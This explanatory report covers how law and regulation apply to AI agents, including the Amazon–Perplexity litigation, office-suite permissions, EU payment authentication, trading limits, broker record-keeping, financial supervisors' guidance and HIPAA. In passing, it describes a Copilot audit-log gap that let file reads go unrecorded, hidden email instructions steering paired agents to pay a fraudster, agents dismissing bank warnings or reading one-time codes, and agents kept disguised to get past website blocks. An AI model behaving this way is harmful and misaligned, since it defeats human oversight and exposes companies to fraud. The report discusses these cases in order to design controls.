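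The judges also relied on the principle that courts should read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. Under Amazon's reading of the law, its own customers might have been guilty of helping Perplexity to break in. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping this way. The digital rights group EFF, whose brief gave the technical description the judges found clearest, said the result was right legally and technically.

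Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. Amazon argued that the assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, which the judges considered a vague injury. It also warned of security risks, but only one of its expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, no federal appeals court had previously ruled on whether agents acting for users may legally access online platforms. The court decided only that Perplexity was probably not the one accessing Amazon. It did not decide whether Amazon's refusal made the access unauthorised, so the decision does not establish that a user's permission is enough. It also left open what would happen if Perplexity exercised more control over the assistant, and whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds.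 In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

A customer may therefore breach a contract with Amazon by using an agent even if the agent's developer breaks no hacking law. In practice, a company whose staff buy supplies this way risks losing its account. The court's reasoning could also affect users in other cases. If the user is the one who accesses a website, the owner of a website harmed by an agent may try to hold the user responsible first, as the gym might have done with Andrew after his agent cancelled a stranger's booking. The Ninth Circuit did not decide that question, and its rulings do not bind courts in Australia, where the gym was.

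Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling and called the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then turned to its contract with customers. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, a new personal agent from Meta. Users who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted.

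Amazon objects to Muse partly on security grounds, saying that it does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and can use them without reading them. Both statements could be true, since a system can hold a password that its model never reads. Amazon also argues that an agent should respect a shop's decision not to take part, as a food delivery app should respect a restaurant's.

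Amazon also has commercial reasons to object. It told reporters that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, and it sells agent products of its own. Perplexity said Amazon sued because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon's site. The dispute shows a problem with requiring agents to identify themselves, as NIST's principles would. Identification lets a website record who really acted, but it also lets the website refuse the agent, so a developer whose product depends on reaching websites that don't want agents has a reason to keep its agent disguised.

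At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge's latest ruling, issued by 1 December, dismissed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). At this stage a judge asks whether the claims could succeed if Amazon's allegations are true, so Amazon still has to prove them.

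### Identities and permissions in office suites

In an office suite, one company usually controls both the agent's access and the files it works on, so it can control the agent more easily than an online shop can control one running in a stranger's browser. The built-in assistants in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace work with the access of the employee using them. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, searches the employee's mail, chats and documents, and returns only material the employee has permission to view.

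An agent that runs with no employee present needs its own identity. Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID in May 2025 to register agents in the same directory as a company's staff. An administrator can see each agent separately, set conditions on its access and disable it without locking anyone out. In Google Workspace, developers have commonly used a service account for this. An administrator can give that account domain-wide delegation, which lets it act as any employee within chosen scopes. This is convenient for a program that manages everyone's calendar, but a log may name the employee the program impersonated.

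Microsoft distinguishes delegated permissions from application permissions. With a delegated permission, the agent can do only what both the grant and the employee's own rights allow. An application permission to read mail covers every mailbox in the company unless an administrator narrows it. The administrator could restrict the invoice agent to the mailbox that receives invoices and the one document site that holds supplier records. Google offers a scope that covers only the files a user has opened or created with a particular app, rather than the user's whole drive.

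Administrators can also decide which agents employees may connect. Both suites let them approve or block outside apps, and Microsoft lets them review agents that employees want to publish to colleagues. In mid-2025 Microsoft changed its default so that employees could no longer give third-party apps access to files and sites without an administrator's consent. Google's default has been more permissive, with users making most such choices unless an administrator restricts them. These approvals apply to the agent as a whole, not to individual messages it sends.

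### Files that were shared too widely

An agent with an employee's access can reach files that colleagues shared too widely by mistake, even years ago. Suppose a manager saves a spreadsheet of salaries on a site that everyone in the company can open, and it goes unnoticed for years because nobody knows where to look. When an employee asks an assistant what people in the department earn, the assistant searches everything the employee may view and could answer from the spreadsheet. It passes every permission check because the employee has access to the file.

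Wide editing rights are more dangerous when the invoice agent has them. If all staff can edit the spreadsheet of supplier records, an agent with an employee's access can too, which defeats the rule that checks account numbers against those records.

The obvious remedy is to correct the files' sharing settings, but a large company may have millions of files. Microsoft provides reports on widely shared sites and lets administrators temporarily limit both company-wide search and Copilot to up to 100 approved sites. Companies can also label documents as confidential and set rules that keep Copilot from processing them. In Google Workspace, a file's owner can stop viewers from downloading, printing or copying it, and Google's assistant then doesn't use the file when answering those viewers.

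Software outside the model enforces these restrictions, and that software can still have faults. In early 2026 Microsoft confirmed that Copilot had been summarising messages in users' Sent and Drafts folders even when a label and a rule should have excluded them. The users already had access to their own mail, so the fault did not show anyone a stranger's messages. But a company that had set such a rule could not have learned from the settings page that it was not working.

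### A file summary without an audit entry

Microsoft 365 normally records Copilot's use of a file. The audit entry lists the user, the time, the application and the files Copilot drew on. Microsoft stores the text of the question and answer separately, so an investigator may need both the entry and the text to understand what happened.

In August 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, disclosed a gap in Copilot's audit log. When he asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it, Copilot produced the summary, but the log did not show that it had read the file. An employee preparing to leave with confidential information could have used the same request to keep that access out of the log. Korman pointed out that the gap could also arise by accident, because an ordinary user might ask for a summary in that form.

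Korman reported the fault to Microsoft in early July, and Microsoft fixed it in mid-August. The company rated the fault "important", one level below its most serious category. Microsoft did not give it an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, because the fix reached customers automatically. It also told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described the same fault about a year earlier.

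The automatic fix protected later records but could not restore missing ones. A company that searched its log in spring 2025 to find out who had read a document might have reached the wrong conclusion, and without a notice it had no reason to look again. A hash chain would not have helped, because the software never wrote the entry. Companies can test for such gaps by having an agent read a marked file in several ways and checking that each reading appears in the log.

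### Defaults, options and obligations

Of the 21 production systems that Wang and colleagues examined, 14 let people set rules in advance and 16 let them limit the agent's scope. Whether a control protects a company depends on who has to switch it on and who can switch it off.

| Control | Status | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts in Claude and Codex, as tested in mid-2026 | Default | The vendor sets the default; the user can change it |
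| Site lists and payment confirmations in Chrome's agent | Default | Google |
| Running the Atlas agent logged out | Optional | The user |
| Copilot's limit to what the employee may view | Default | Microsoft, though the result depends on how staff share files |
| Limiting Copilot to approved sites, or excluding labelled files | Optional | The company's administrator |
| Audit entries for Copilot | Default | Microsoft and the company's administrator |
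| Amazon's ban on unauthorised agents | Imposed by contract | Amazon |
| Logs and human oversight for high-risk uses in the EU | Imposed by law from December 2027 | Legislators |

No general AI law requires approval prompts or site limits for an agent that shops or sorts email, but a company can require them through its settings or contracts. The company also has to check that default settings meet any legal duties that do apply. For example, Microsoft's standard audit log keeps entries for 180 days. A company that used Copilot to rank job applicants would have to keep logs for at least six months under the EU AI Act. If it relied on the standard log, its entries would be deleted at least a day too early.

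## What financial rules already demand

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires securities brokers to keep some records for three years and others for six, so a broker whose records disappeared after 180 days would break the law. Financial rules also set specific duties for approving payments, separating accounting roles and limiting trades. Their drafters had people and ordinary software in mind, but the duties still apply when a bank, listed company or broker gives the work to an agent.

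### One approval for one payment

EU law requires banks and other payment firms to use strong customer authentication for most payments that a payer starts online. They must check at least two independent elements of different kinds: something only the payer knows (such as a password), something only the payer has (such as a registered phone), or something the payer is (such as a fingerprint).

For remote payments, the bank must also tie the authentication to the payment itself, which is called dynamic linking. Article 5 of the EU regulation, which UK law reproduces in *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, sets four conditions:

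- The payer must know the amount and the payee.
- The authentication must produce a code specific to that amount and payee.
- The bank may accept the code only for the same amount and payee.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The law does not require a particular technology. The Official Journal of the European Union (2018) lists one-time passwords and digital signatures among the options. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, adds that the payer's device does not have to generate the authentication code.

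Suppose the company in the invoice example banks in the EU. The agent prepares the $4,800 payment, and the bank sends the amount and payee to the finance manager's phone. The manager confirms with a fingerprint. If the agent or an attacker then changes the account number, the authentication code no longer matches the payment and the bank must reject it. EU law therefore requires for payments the same protection that Kodathala and colleagues built for tool calls.

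Like that design, dynamic linking would still let the manager approve the false invoice, because Article 5 requires the bank to show who will receive the money but not who received it last time.

Since October 2025, EU rules have required banks in the euro area to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before the payer authorises a transfer in euros. If an agent enters a real supplier's name with a fraudster's account number, the bank should warn of a mismatch. The payer can still go ahead, and a business that sends many payments as a package can opt out of the check. An agent that handles the warning could dismiss it, so the company should have its software send every mismatch to a person.

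Dynamic linking is weaker for packages of payments in another way. If the agent submits the day's invoices together, the code must be specific to the total and the payees. According to a question submitted to the EBA, such a file may contain thousands of account numbers. The code can prevent a later change to any of them, but nobody is likely to read them all before approving.

The bank may also skip strong authentication in some cases. These exemptions largely determine how much an agent can pay without a person:

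| Exemption | What it covers | Effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payees | Payees on a list that the payer has confirmed with the bank | It can pay listed suppliers, but a new account needs authentication |
| Recurring payments | The same amount to the same payee, after the first payment | It can pay a fixed rent but not a varying bill |
| Small remote payments | Up to €30 each, until the payer reaches a total of €100 or five payments, depending on the bank | It can make a few small purchases |
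| Corporate payment systems | Dedicated business systems that the authorities accept as equally secure | It may be able to pay any amount without anyone authenticating each payment |

The trusted-payee list suits the invoice task well. It works like the rule on supplier accounts, except that the bank keeps the list, out of the agent's reach. It limits only who can be paid, so the company still needs its own limit on amounts. By contrast, a company that connects its agent to a system covered by the corporate exemption may lose the one approval that the law would otherwise have required.

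An agent can also defeat the authentication by holding the elements itself. A password that the agent knows is no longer something only the payer knows. If the agent can also read the one-time code in a mailbox, as Comet's assistant did in Brave's test, the bank receives two correct elements even though no person took part.

### Standing consent to future purchases

Dynamic linking depends on the payer knowing the amount and the payee in advance. A customer who tells an agent to reorder groceries every week, for up to €100 and from whichever shop is cheapest, knows neither. The exemption for recurring payments does not help, because it requires the same amount and the same payee each time. Subscriptions avoid the problem because the customer authenticates once and the merchant then takes each payment. But this requires the customer to choose the merchant at the start, and a shopping agent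 is meant to choose one later.

It is also unclear who would bear the loss from a bad purchase. EU law lets payers reclaim some payments taken by or through a merchant if their consent did not state the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. A shopping agent sees the exact price at the checkout and accepts it. If the agent's acceptance counts as the customer's consent to that amount, the customer cannot use this rule to get a refund, but if it doesn't, the merchant may have to return money for an order it filled correctly.

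The Mills Review, which the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned, addressed these questions in July 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it concluded that consumers must be able to give agents authority that is limited, revocable and verifiable, and it criticised current consent models. It also called for each agent to have its own identity, so that a firm can tell who is acting and for whom. The UK does not define such an identity, and the review warned that private standards could develop separately and be incompatible.

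UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, had raised similar concerns, saying it was unclear how existing principles apply to agents, particularly on liability. The FCA is considering changes to the payment rules, which Payment Expert (2026) suggests could form part of a wider reform already under way with the Treasury. In the EU, a new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the current law, and the law firm Dudkowiak expects it to apply in 2028.

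Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the user sign a statement of what the agent may buy, with limits on price and time, which the merchant and the payment firm can verify. The signed statement would be good evidence of what the user wanted, but it doesn't by itself satisfy Article 5 because it doesn't name one amount and one payee.

### Separating duties in company accounts

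Segregation of duties is the rule that no one person or system may request, approve and carry out the same transaction. It is meant to ensure that one person acting alone cannot steal money or let a mistake through. The agent in the invoice example breaks this rule by design because it can read the invoice, edit the supplier's bank details and send the money.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes internal controls a legal concern for companies that report to the SEC, mainly listed ones. Section 302 requires the chief executive and finance chief to certify in the company's periodic reports that they are responsible for its internal controls and have evaluated them. Section 404 requires management to assess each year whether the controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report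 faces up to 20 years in prison. An older provision requires controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions happen only as management has authorised.

None of these provisions prescribes how a company must divide its duties. The requirement comes indirectly, through the control framework that most companies use for their assessment, which expects management to separate incompatible duties or to find another control where that is impractical. For the invoice agent, a workable division might be:

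| Duty | Who performs it | What they must not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | A records clerk, after phoning the supplier | Prepare or approve payments |
| Prepare the payment | The agent | Edit supplier records or approve payments |
| Approve an exception | The finance manager | Edit supplier records |
| Compare the bank statement with the accounts | An accountant | Take part in any of the steps above |

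The three-way match, a common purchasing control, compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record. It would not have helped here, because the goods arrived and the amount was right, so all three would have agreed. The protection has to come from whoever controls the bank details.

This fraud predates AI agents. In October 2018 the SEC reported on nine listed companies that had lost nearly $100 million to fraudsters who posed by email as executives or suppliers. One company changed a supplier's bank details on a false request, then paid eight invoices totaling $1.5 million. It discovered the fraud when the real supplier complained about overdue bills. The SEC charged none of the nine but warned companies to consider such frauds when designing the controls the law requires.

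A loss of $4,800 is small for a listed company, but auditors judge a weakness by the errors it could have allowed. After the false payment, the accounts show the supplier's bill as settled although the company still owes the money. If the agent pays $40 million a year under the same rule, the auditor has to consider how large the total error could become before anyone noticed. If the weakness is serious enough, management must report that its controls are not effective, even if the accounts turn out to be right.

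The rule also relies on the preparer and the approver being unlikely to fail together, which may not be true of agents. A company could have one agent prepare payments and another approve them, each with its own identity, and someone reviewing access rights would find nothing wrong. But if both agents run on the same model and read the same email, a single hidden instruction could cause the first to prepare an improper payment and the second to approve it. Two employees can also make the same mistake, but they are less likely to make it for the same reason at the same time. A better test than counting identities is whether any single email, person or change of settings could get a payment through both steps. If so, the two steps are effectively a single control, even though the company's records list them separately.

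The same test applies to whoever configures the agents. An administrator who can rewrite the payment rule, raise the limit and add a supplier holds all the roles, even without handling a payment. Companies already restrict who may change accounting software and require someone else to approve the change. They would need to apply the same controls to a new model, instruction or tool for the agent.

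### Limits that act before an order leaves

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, puts an enforcement point in front of the stock market. It binds brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so. They must have automated controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would:

- take the customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- fall outside set bounds on price or size, or look like a duplicate
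- break a rule that the broker must satisfy before entering an order, such as a ban on trading a particular share

The first of these applies to a running total, so it catches many small actions that would each pass a check on their own. The broker chooses the limits, which must suit its business. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

The rule also requires the controls to be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for customers that are brokers themselves. A broker therefore cannot leave the controls to a customer's trading software or, by the same reasoning, to a customer's agent. If the broker runs its own agent, it should keep the limits where the agent cannot change them.

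### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lacked such limits on 1 August 2012. The account below of what happened that day follows the SEC's October 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to market. The code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 the firm moved the part of the program that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete.

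In the last days of July, a technician installing the new code missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When trading opened, the switch still started Power Peg on that server, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders had been filled.

The router sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight traded 397 million shares, ended up with unwanted positions worth several billion dollars, and lost more than $460 million. While looking for the cause, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers start Power Peg too.

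Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to the router and to an error mentioning Power Peg. Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and which staff did not generally read.

The account in which the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm's positions after each trade appeared on a separate screen, which helped only if someone was watching. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, reaching about $6.65 billion counting both purchases and sales. A working limit would have stopped the router within about a second. If a person had noticed the problem at once and taken a minute to respond, the positions would already have reached about $150 million.

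The SEC found that Knight lacked an adequate control at the last point before orders left, such as a check comparing orders leaving the router with those entering it. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

Although no language model was involved, the lesson about timing also applies to agents. Logs and alerts are of little use when losses grow faster than anyone can read.

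### A stop function

EU rules on algorithmic trading also require firms to be able to stop the trading. The rules cover any trading in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. An agent that places its own orders would fit this definition.

An investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise it could only cancel everything. A firm that runs several agents therefore has to record the agent as well as the account on every order.

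Stopping cancels waiting orders but cannot reverse completed trades, which caused most of Knight's loss. The EU rules therefore also require limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages, and each order counts towards the limits as soon as the firm sends it. After a set number of repeated executions, the software must disable the strategy until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and at its average rate Knight's router would have sent about 7,400 more orders in that time.

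Banks seem less prepared outside trading. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (IT-Online, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders about credit, treasury and risk decisions, in which 42% lacked a defined way to switch off AI models that cross preset limits. The survey also found that 92% had at least one language model in their institution that had been developed or was operating outside formal governance. SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI products to banks, took part in the research, but banks have no obvious reason to exaggerate their use of models outside governance.

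### Records and supervision at brokers

Rule 17a-4 sets how long US brokers must keep their records, and a companion rule sets what many of those records must contain. For each customer order, the broker must record the order's terms, the account, the times of receipt, entry and execution, and who entered or accepted it. The broker must keep these order records for three years, as well as the business communications it sends and receives, including internal ones. It must keep ledgers and daily records of trades for six years.

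The broker must either store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep an audit trail that allows it to recreate the original after any change or deletion. The SEC added the audit-trail option when it amended the rule in 2022. The trail must show each change, when it happened and, where applicable, which individual made it.

A hash chain alone would not satisfy the second option, because it can show that a record was altered but cannot restore the original text. A log that replaces content with hashes before the retention period ends would also fail. A broker that uses an agent to write to clients therefore has to keep the full messages, however sensitive they are.

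Under the rule, an agent's email to a client is clearly a business communication, and a tool call that places an order produces an order record. The rule does not address an employee's instruction to a model, a message from one agent to another, or the model's written reasoning. Brokers have reason to be cautious, since the SEC has fined firms more than a billion dollars in total for failing to keep business messages that employees sent from personal phones. A broker that saves everything avoids that risk but ends up storing more confidential text.

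FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers under the SEC, also requires member firms, under its Rule 3110, to have written procedures and a system for supervising the activities of everyone associated with the firm. Qualified supervisors must review transactions and correspondence and leave written evidence of the review. Supervisors generally may not supervise their own work.

An agent isn't a person associated with the firm, so the rule applies to it through the people who use and oversee it. FINRA's rules on trading algorithms work similarly, requiring the people mainly responsible for designing or supervising an algorithm to pass an examination and register. Every algorithm therefore has an identifiable person responsible for it, but a hurried supervisor may still fully document a review that missed every problem.

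FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025, which creates no new duties, discussed agents directly. FINRA warned that agents may act without a person's approval or beyond their intended authority, and that decisions made in several steps can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. For generative AI in general, it mentioned keeping prompts, outputs and the model version. A broker that followed these suggestions would have most of the information it needs to reconstruct an agent's order, including details that the binding rule does not mention.

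### What supervisors say about agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published its final practices for AI on 15 October 2026. *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes twelve practices, of which four concern governance across the firm and eight cover an AI system's life from first idea to retirement. The FSB warns that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, so an assessment done only before launch could become out of date.

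The FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB strengthened this advice after consultation and dropped a comparison of agents with employees. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that how closely people oversee a system should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable it is. The June draft had suggested human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026).

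These practices are not binding, and according to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB said its draft was not meant to set an international standard or a prescriptive approach. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, asked for principles that firms could apply in proportion to the risk and objected to turning the case studies into prescriptive requirements. A non-prescriptive approach is reasonable for a document covering every kind of AI in every kind of financial firm, but it leaves each firm to choose its own triggers.

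The FCA took a similar course in *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It includes 20 case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful and not a box-ticking exercise, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was accountable, and had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged. Others lacked a formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation.

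The examples create no new expectations, but Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the regulator will expect more as firms give AI more autonomy. The underlying duties already require UK firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers, and the FCA can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In late November the FCA added a page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA reminded firms that responsibility stays with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). An agent's vendor does not take over that responsibility, though it may share the work.

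UK firms report that they still use agents cautiously. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, summarised in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. The results describe only the firms that took part.

The FCA has also said that firms' incident reporting must cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Near-misses are useful because a blocked payment to a fraudster loses no money but still shows how the agent was misled. To report them, a firm must log refused actions as well as completed ones. The regulator plans a framework for agents in finance that would cover identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution,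 which are largely the points where the payment rules fit agents badly.

IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published an AI Supervisory Toolkit in May 2026. The toolkit is for supervisors and places no duties on brokers or fund managers. It may still affect them, because supervisors who use it are likely to start asking firms similar questions.

Singapore has the most detailed proposal for agents. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with financial firms and technology companies. It covers what an agent may do, how software assesses each proposed action before it takes effect, and which records the firm keeps. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

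| Document | Addressed to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| FSB's sound practices | Financial firms and their boards | Voluntary |
| FCA's examples | Firms that the FCA regulates | Illustrative, but the rules they illustrate are binding |
| FINRA's oversight report | US brokers | No new duties, but it draws on binding rules |
| IOSCO's toolkit | Securities regulators | Voluntary |
| SAFR | Financial firms that use agents | An industry proposal |

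### A share sale under SAFR

SAFR is for agents that act and do not merely advise. Fintech News Singapore lists payments, trading orders and credit approvals among the actions it covers. Suppose a fund manager uses an agent to sell shares when investors withdraw money. With invented figures, SAFR's checkpoints might work as follows:

1. The firm sets the agent's authority in advance. It may sell shares from one fund, up to $1 million a day, to meet withdrawals.
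2. At 11:20 the agent proposes to sell $400,000 of shares. The order has not yet gone to the market.
3. The software checks the fund, the purpose and the day's total. The agent has already sent orders for $700,000, so this one would bring the total to $1.1 million.
4. Because the total exceeds the limit, the software holds the order and refers it to a trader, who sees the proposal, the total and the withdrawals behind it.
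5. The trader refuses the order but says that the agent may propose a smaller one. The software records the proposal, the rule it broke and the trader's decision.
6. The agent proposes to sell $300,000. The software checks this as a new action, finds that the total is exactly $1 million, records its decision and releases the order.
7. That evening the firm finds that it had counted one withdrawal twice. It uses the records to trace the unnecessary sale, and decides whether to buy the shares back and compensate the fund.

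The total in step 3 has to include unfilled orders. If it counted only completed sales, the agent could send ten orders within a second, before the first was filled, and each would pass. This is why the EU's trading rules count an order as soon as the firm sends it.

Software makes most of the decisions here because agents can act faster than people can practically intervene. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* gives this reason for the framework. The trader sees only the exceptions, but if a fault produced thousands of them, the trader would be overwhelmed, as Knight's staff were. The software should therefore suspend the agent after a few refusals instead of sending more requests.

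The double-counted withdrawal passed every check because the checks compared the order with the agent's authority, not with what the investors had asked for. A firm that adopts SAFR still has to decide which facts its software will verify and against which source.

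## What clinical rules already demand

US law generally lets software prepare a prescription but requires a licensed practitioner to authorise it before a pharmacy dispenses the drug. Other rules cover who may read the patient's record, what the record system must log and when the software counts as a medical device. Most of these rules predate language models, so a clinic has to work out how they apply to an agent.

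### A renewal request, step by step

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to handle prescription renewal requests. A patient asks for another 90 days of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The agent opens her record, finds the drug on her medication list, drafts the renewal and queues it for her doctor's signature. A kidney specialist stopped the drug last week because her potassium was dangerously high. The specialist's letter is in the record, but nobody has updated the medication list.

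| Step | Main US rule | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the record | HIPAA Security Rule, on access rights and user identification | The clinic grants the access |
| It reads the contents | HIPAA Privacy Rule, on the minimum necessary | The clinic decides which parts the agent needs |
| It drafts the renewal | Medical device law, if the software falls within it | The developer |
| It places the draft in the queue | No specific federal rule for most drugs | The clinic decides whether to allow it |
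| Someone signs the order | State prescribing law, plus federal rules for controlled substances | A licensed practitioner |
| Someone checks the log | HIPAA Security Rule, on audit controls and activity review | The clinic |

The draft looks ordinary, like the false invoice. Whether the patient gets a drug that could harm her depends on whether the agent read the letter and whether the doctor learns of it before signing.

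### Access and logging under HIPAA

HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, binds health insurers, most care providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. An agent's vendor would usually be such a contractor, so a clinic using the agent needs a written contract that commits the vendor to HIPAA's Security Rule. If the vendor passes patient data to a model provider, the two companies need a similar contract.

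The Security Rule requires the clinic to allow access only to the "persons or software programs" to which it has granted rights, according to eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, current to July 2026. That wording covers an agent, so the clinic should decide what the agent itself may open rather than rely on the rights of a doctor whose login it uses.

The rule on identification fits agents less well. The clinic must assign each user a unique name or number, but eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access. It is unclear whether a program is an entity, so the clinic might argue that its agent needs no identity of its own. But if the agent shared the doctor's login, the clinic could not track which of them did what, which is the purpose of the rule.

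The clinic must have a way to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data, but the rule doesn't list the fields a log entry must contain. An entry showing that the doctor's account opened the record at 9:14 might be enough, even if the agent was using the account and the log doesn't show which letters it read. The clinic must also review its logs regularly, but the rule sets no interval.

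Access logs can record improper activity long before anyone reviews them. HIPAA Journal describes two cases in which routine log audits revealed that employees had been looking at patients' records improperly for more than 12 months. An agent with the same access could open far more records before anyone checked.

Some of the rule's detailed specifications are "required" and others are "addressable". A clinic may omit an addressable measure if it documents why the measure would not be reasonable and appropriate, and adopts an equivalent where that is reasonable. Unique identification and log review are required. Encryption and the procedures for granting and changing access are addressable.

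### How much of the record the agent may read

The Privacy Rule's "minimum necessary" standard resembles least privilege, but it applies to information and not to actions. A clinic must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request no more patient information than the purpose needs. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, from the US health department, lists the exceptions:

- disclosures to a care provider, or requests by one, for treatment
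- disclosures to the patient
- uses and disclosures that the patient has authorised
- those needed to comply with HIPAA's rules on standard transactions, or that other laws require
- disclosures to the department for enforcement

The treatment exception covers only disclosures and requests, so the kidney specialist may send the clinic the full file. It does not mention uses, such as the clinic's own agent reading a record the clinic already holds. For uses, the clinic's policies must identify who needs access, to which categories of information and under what conditions. HHS says that a hospital may let doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment see the entire record, as long as its policy states this explicitly and justifies it. A clinic could presumably write a similar policy for a renewal agent.

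The clinic would have good reason to let the agent read more than the medication list and prescription history, because those records alone would not show that the specialist had stopped the drug. Read-only access would have protected Yue's inbox, but here reading too little is also a danger. The clinic can restrict actions more safely than reading, for example by letting the agent see letters and test results but not sign orders or change the medication list. If the same agent also answers insurers' questions about bills, the clinic should give it narrower access for that work, which counts as payment rather than treatment.

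In 2021 HHS proposed an exception to the standard for disclosures used to coordinate an individual's care. It dropped the exception from the final rule because commenters persuaded it that the change would erode public confidence, according to National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*. HHS published the rule on 19 November 2026. It takes effect on 19 January 2027 (both dates are in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*), and organisations must comply with most of it by 19 July.

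### The delayed revision of the Security Rule

The November rule left the Security Rule unchanged, but HHS had separately proposed revising it in January 2025. The revision would remove the distinction between required and addressable specifications and make encryption and multi-factor authentication compulsory in most cases. Two of the proposed changes matter particularly for agents. Authentication now means confirming that a person is who they claim to be, and the new definition would also cover technology assets, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). National Law Review reports that the clinic would also have to monitor activity in its systems in real time. That could expose a misbehaving agent much sooner than an occasional audit would.

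None of this is in force. The government's 2026 regulatory agenda reclassified the revision as a long-term action and moved the projected final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clinics would then have several months to comply, so the duties are unlikely to apply before 2028.

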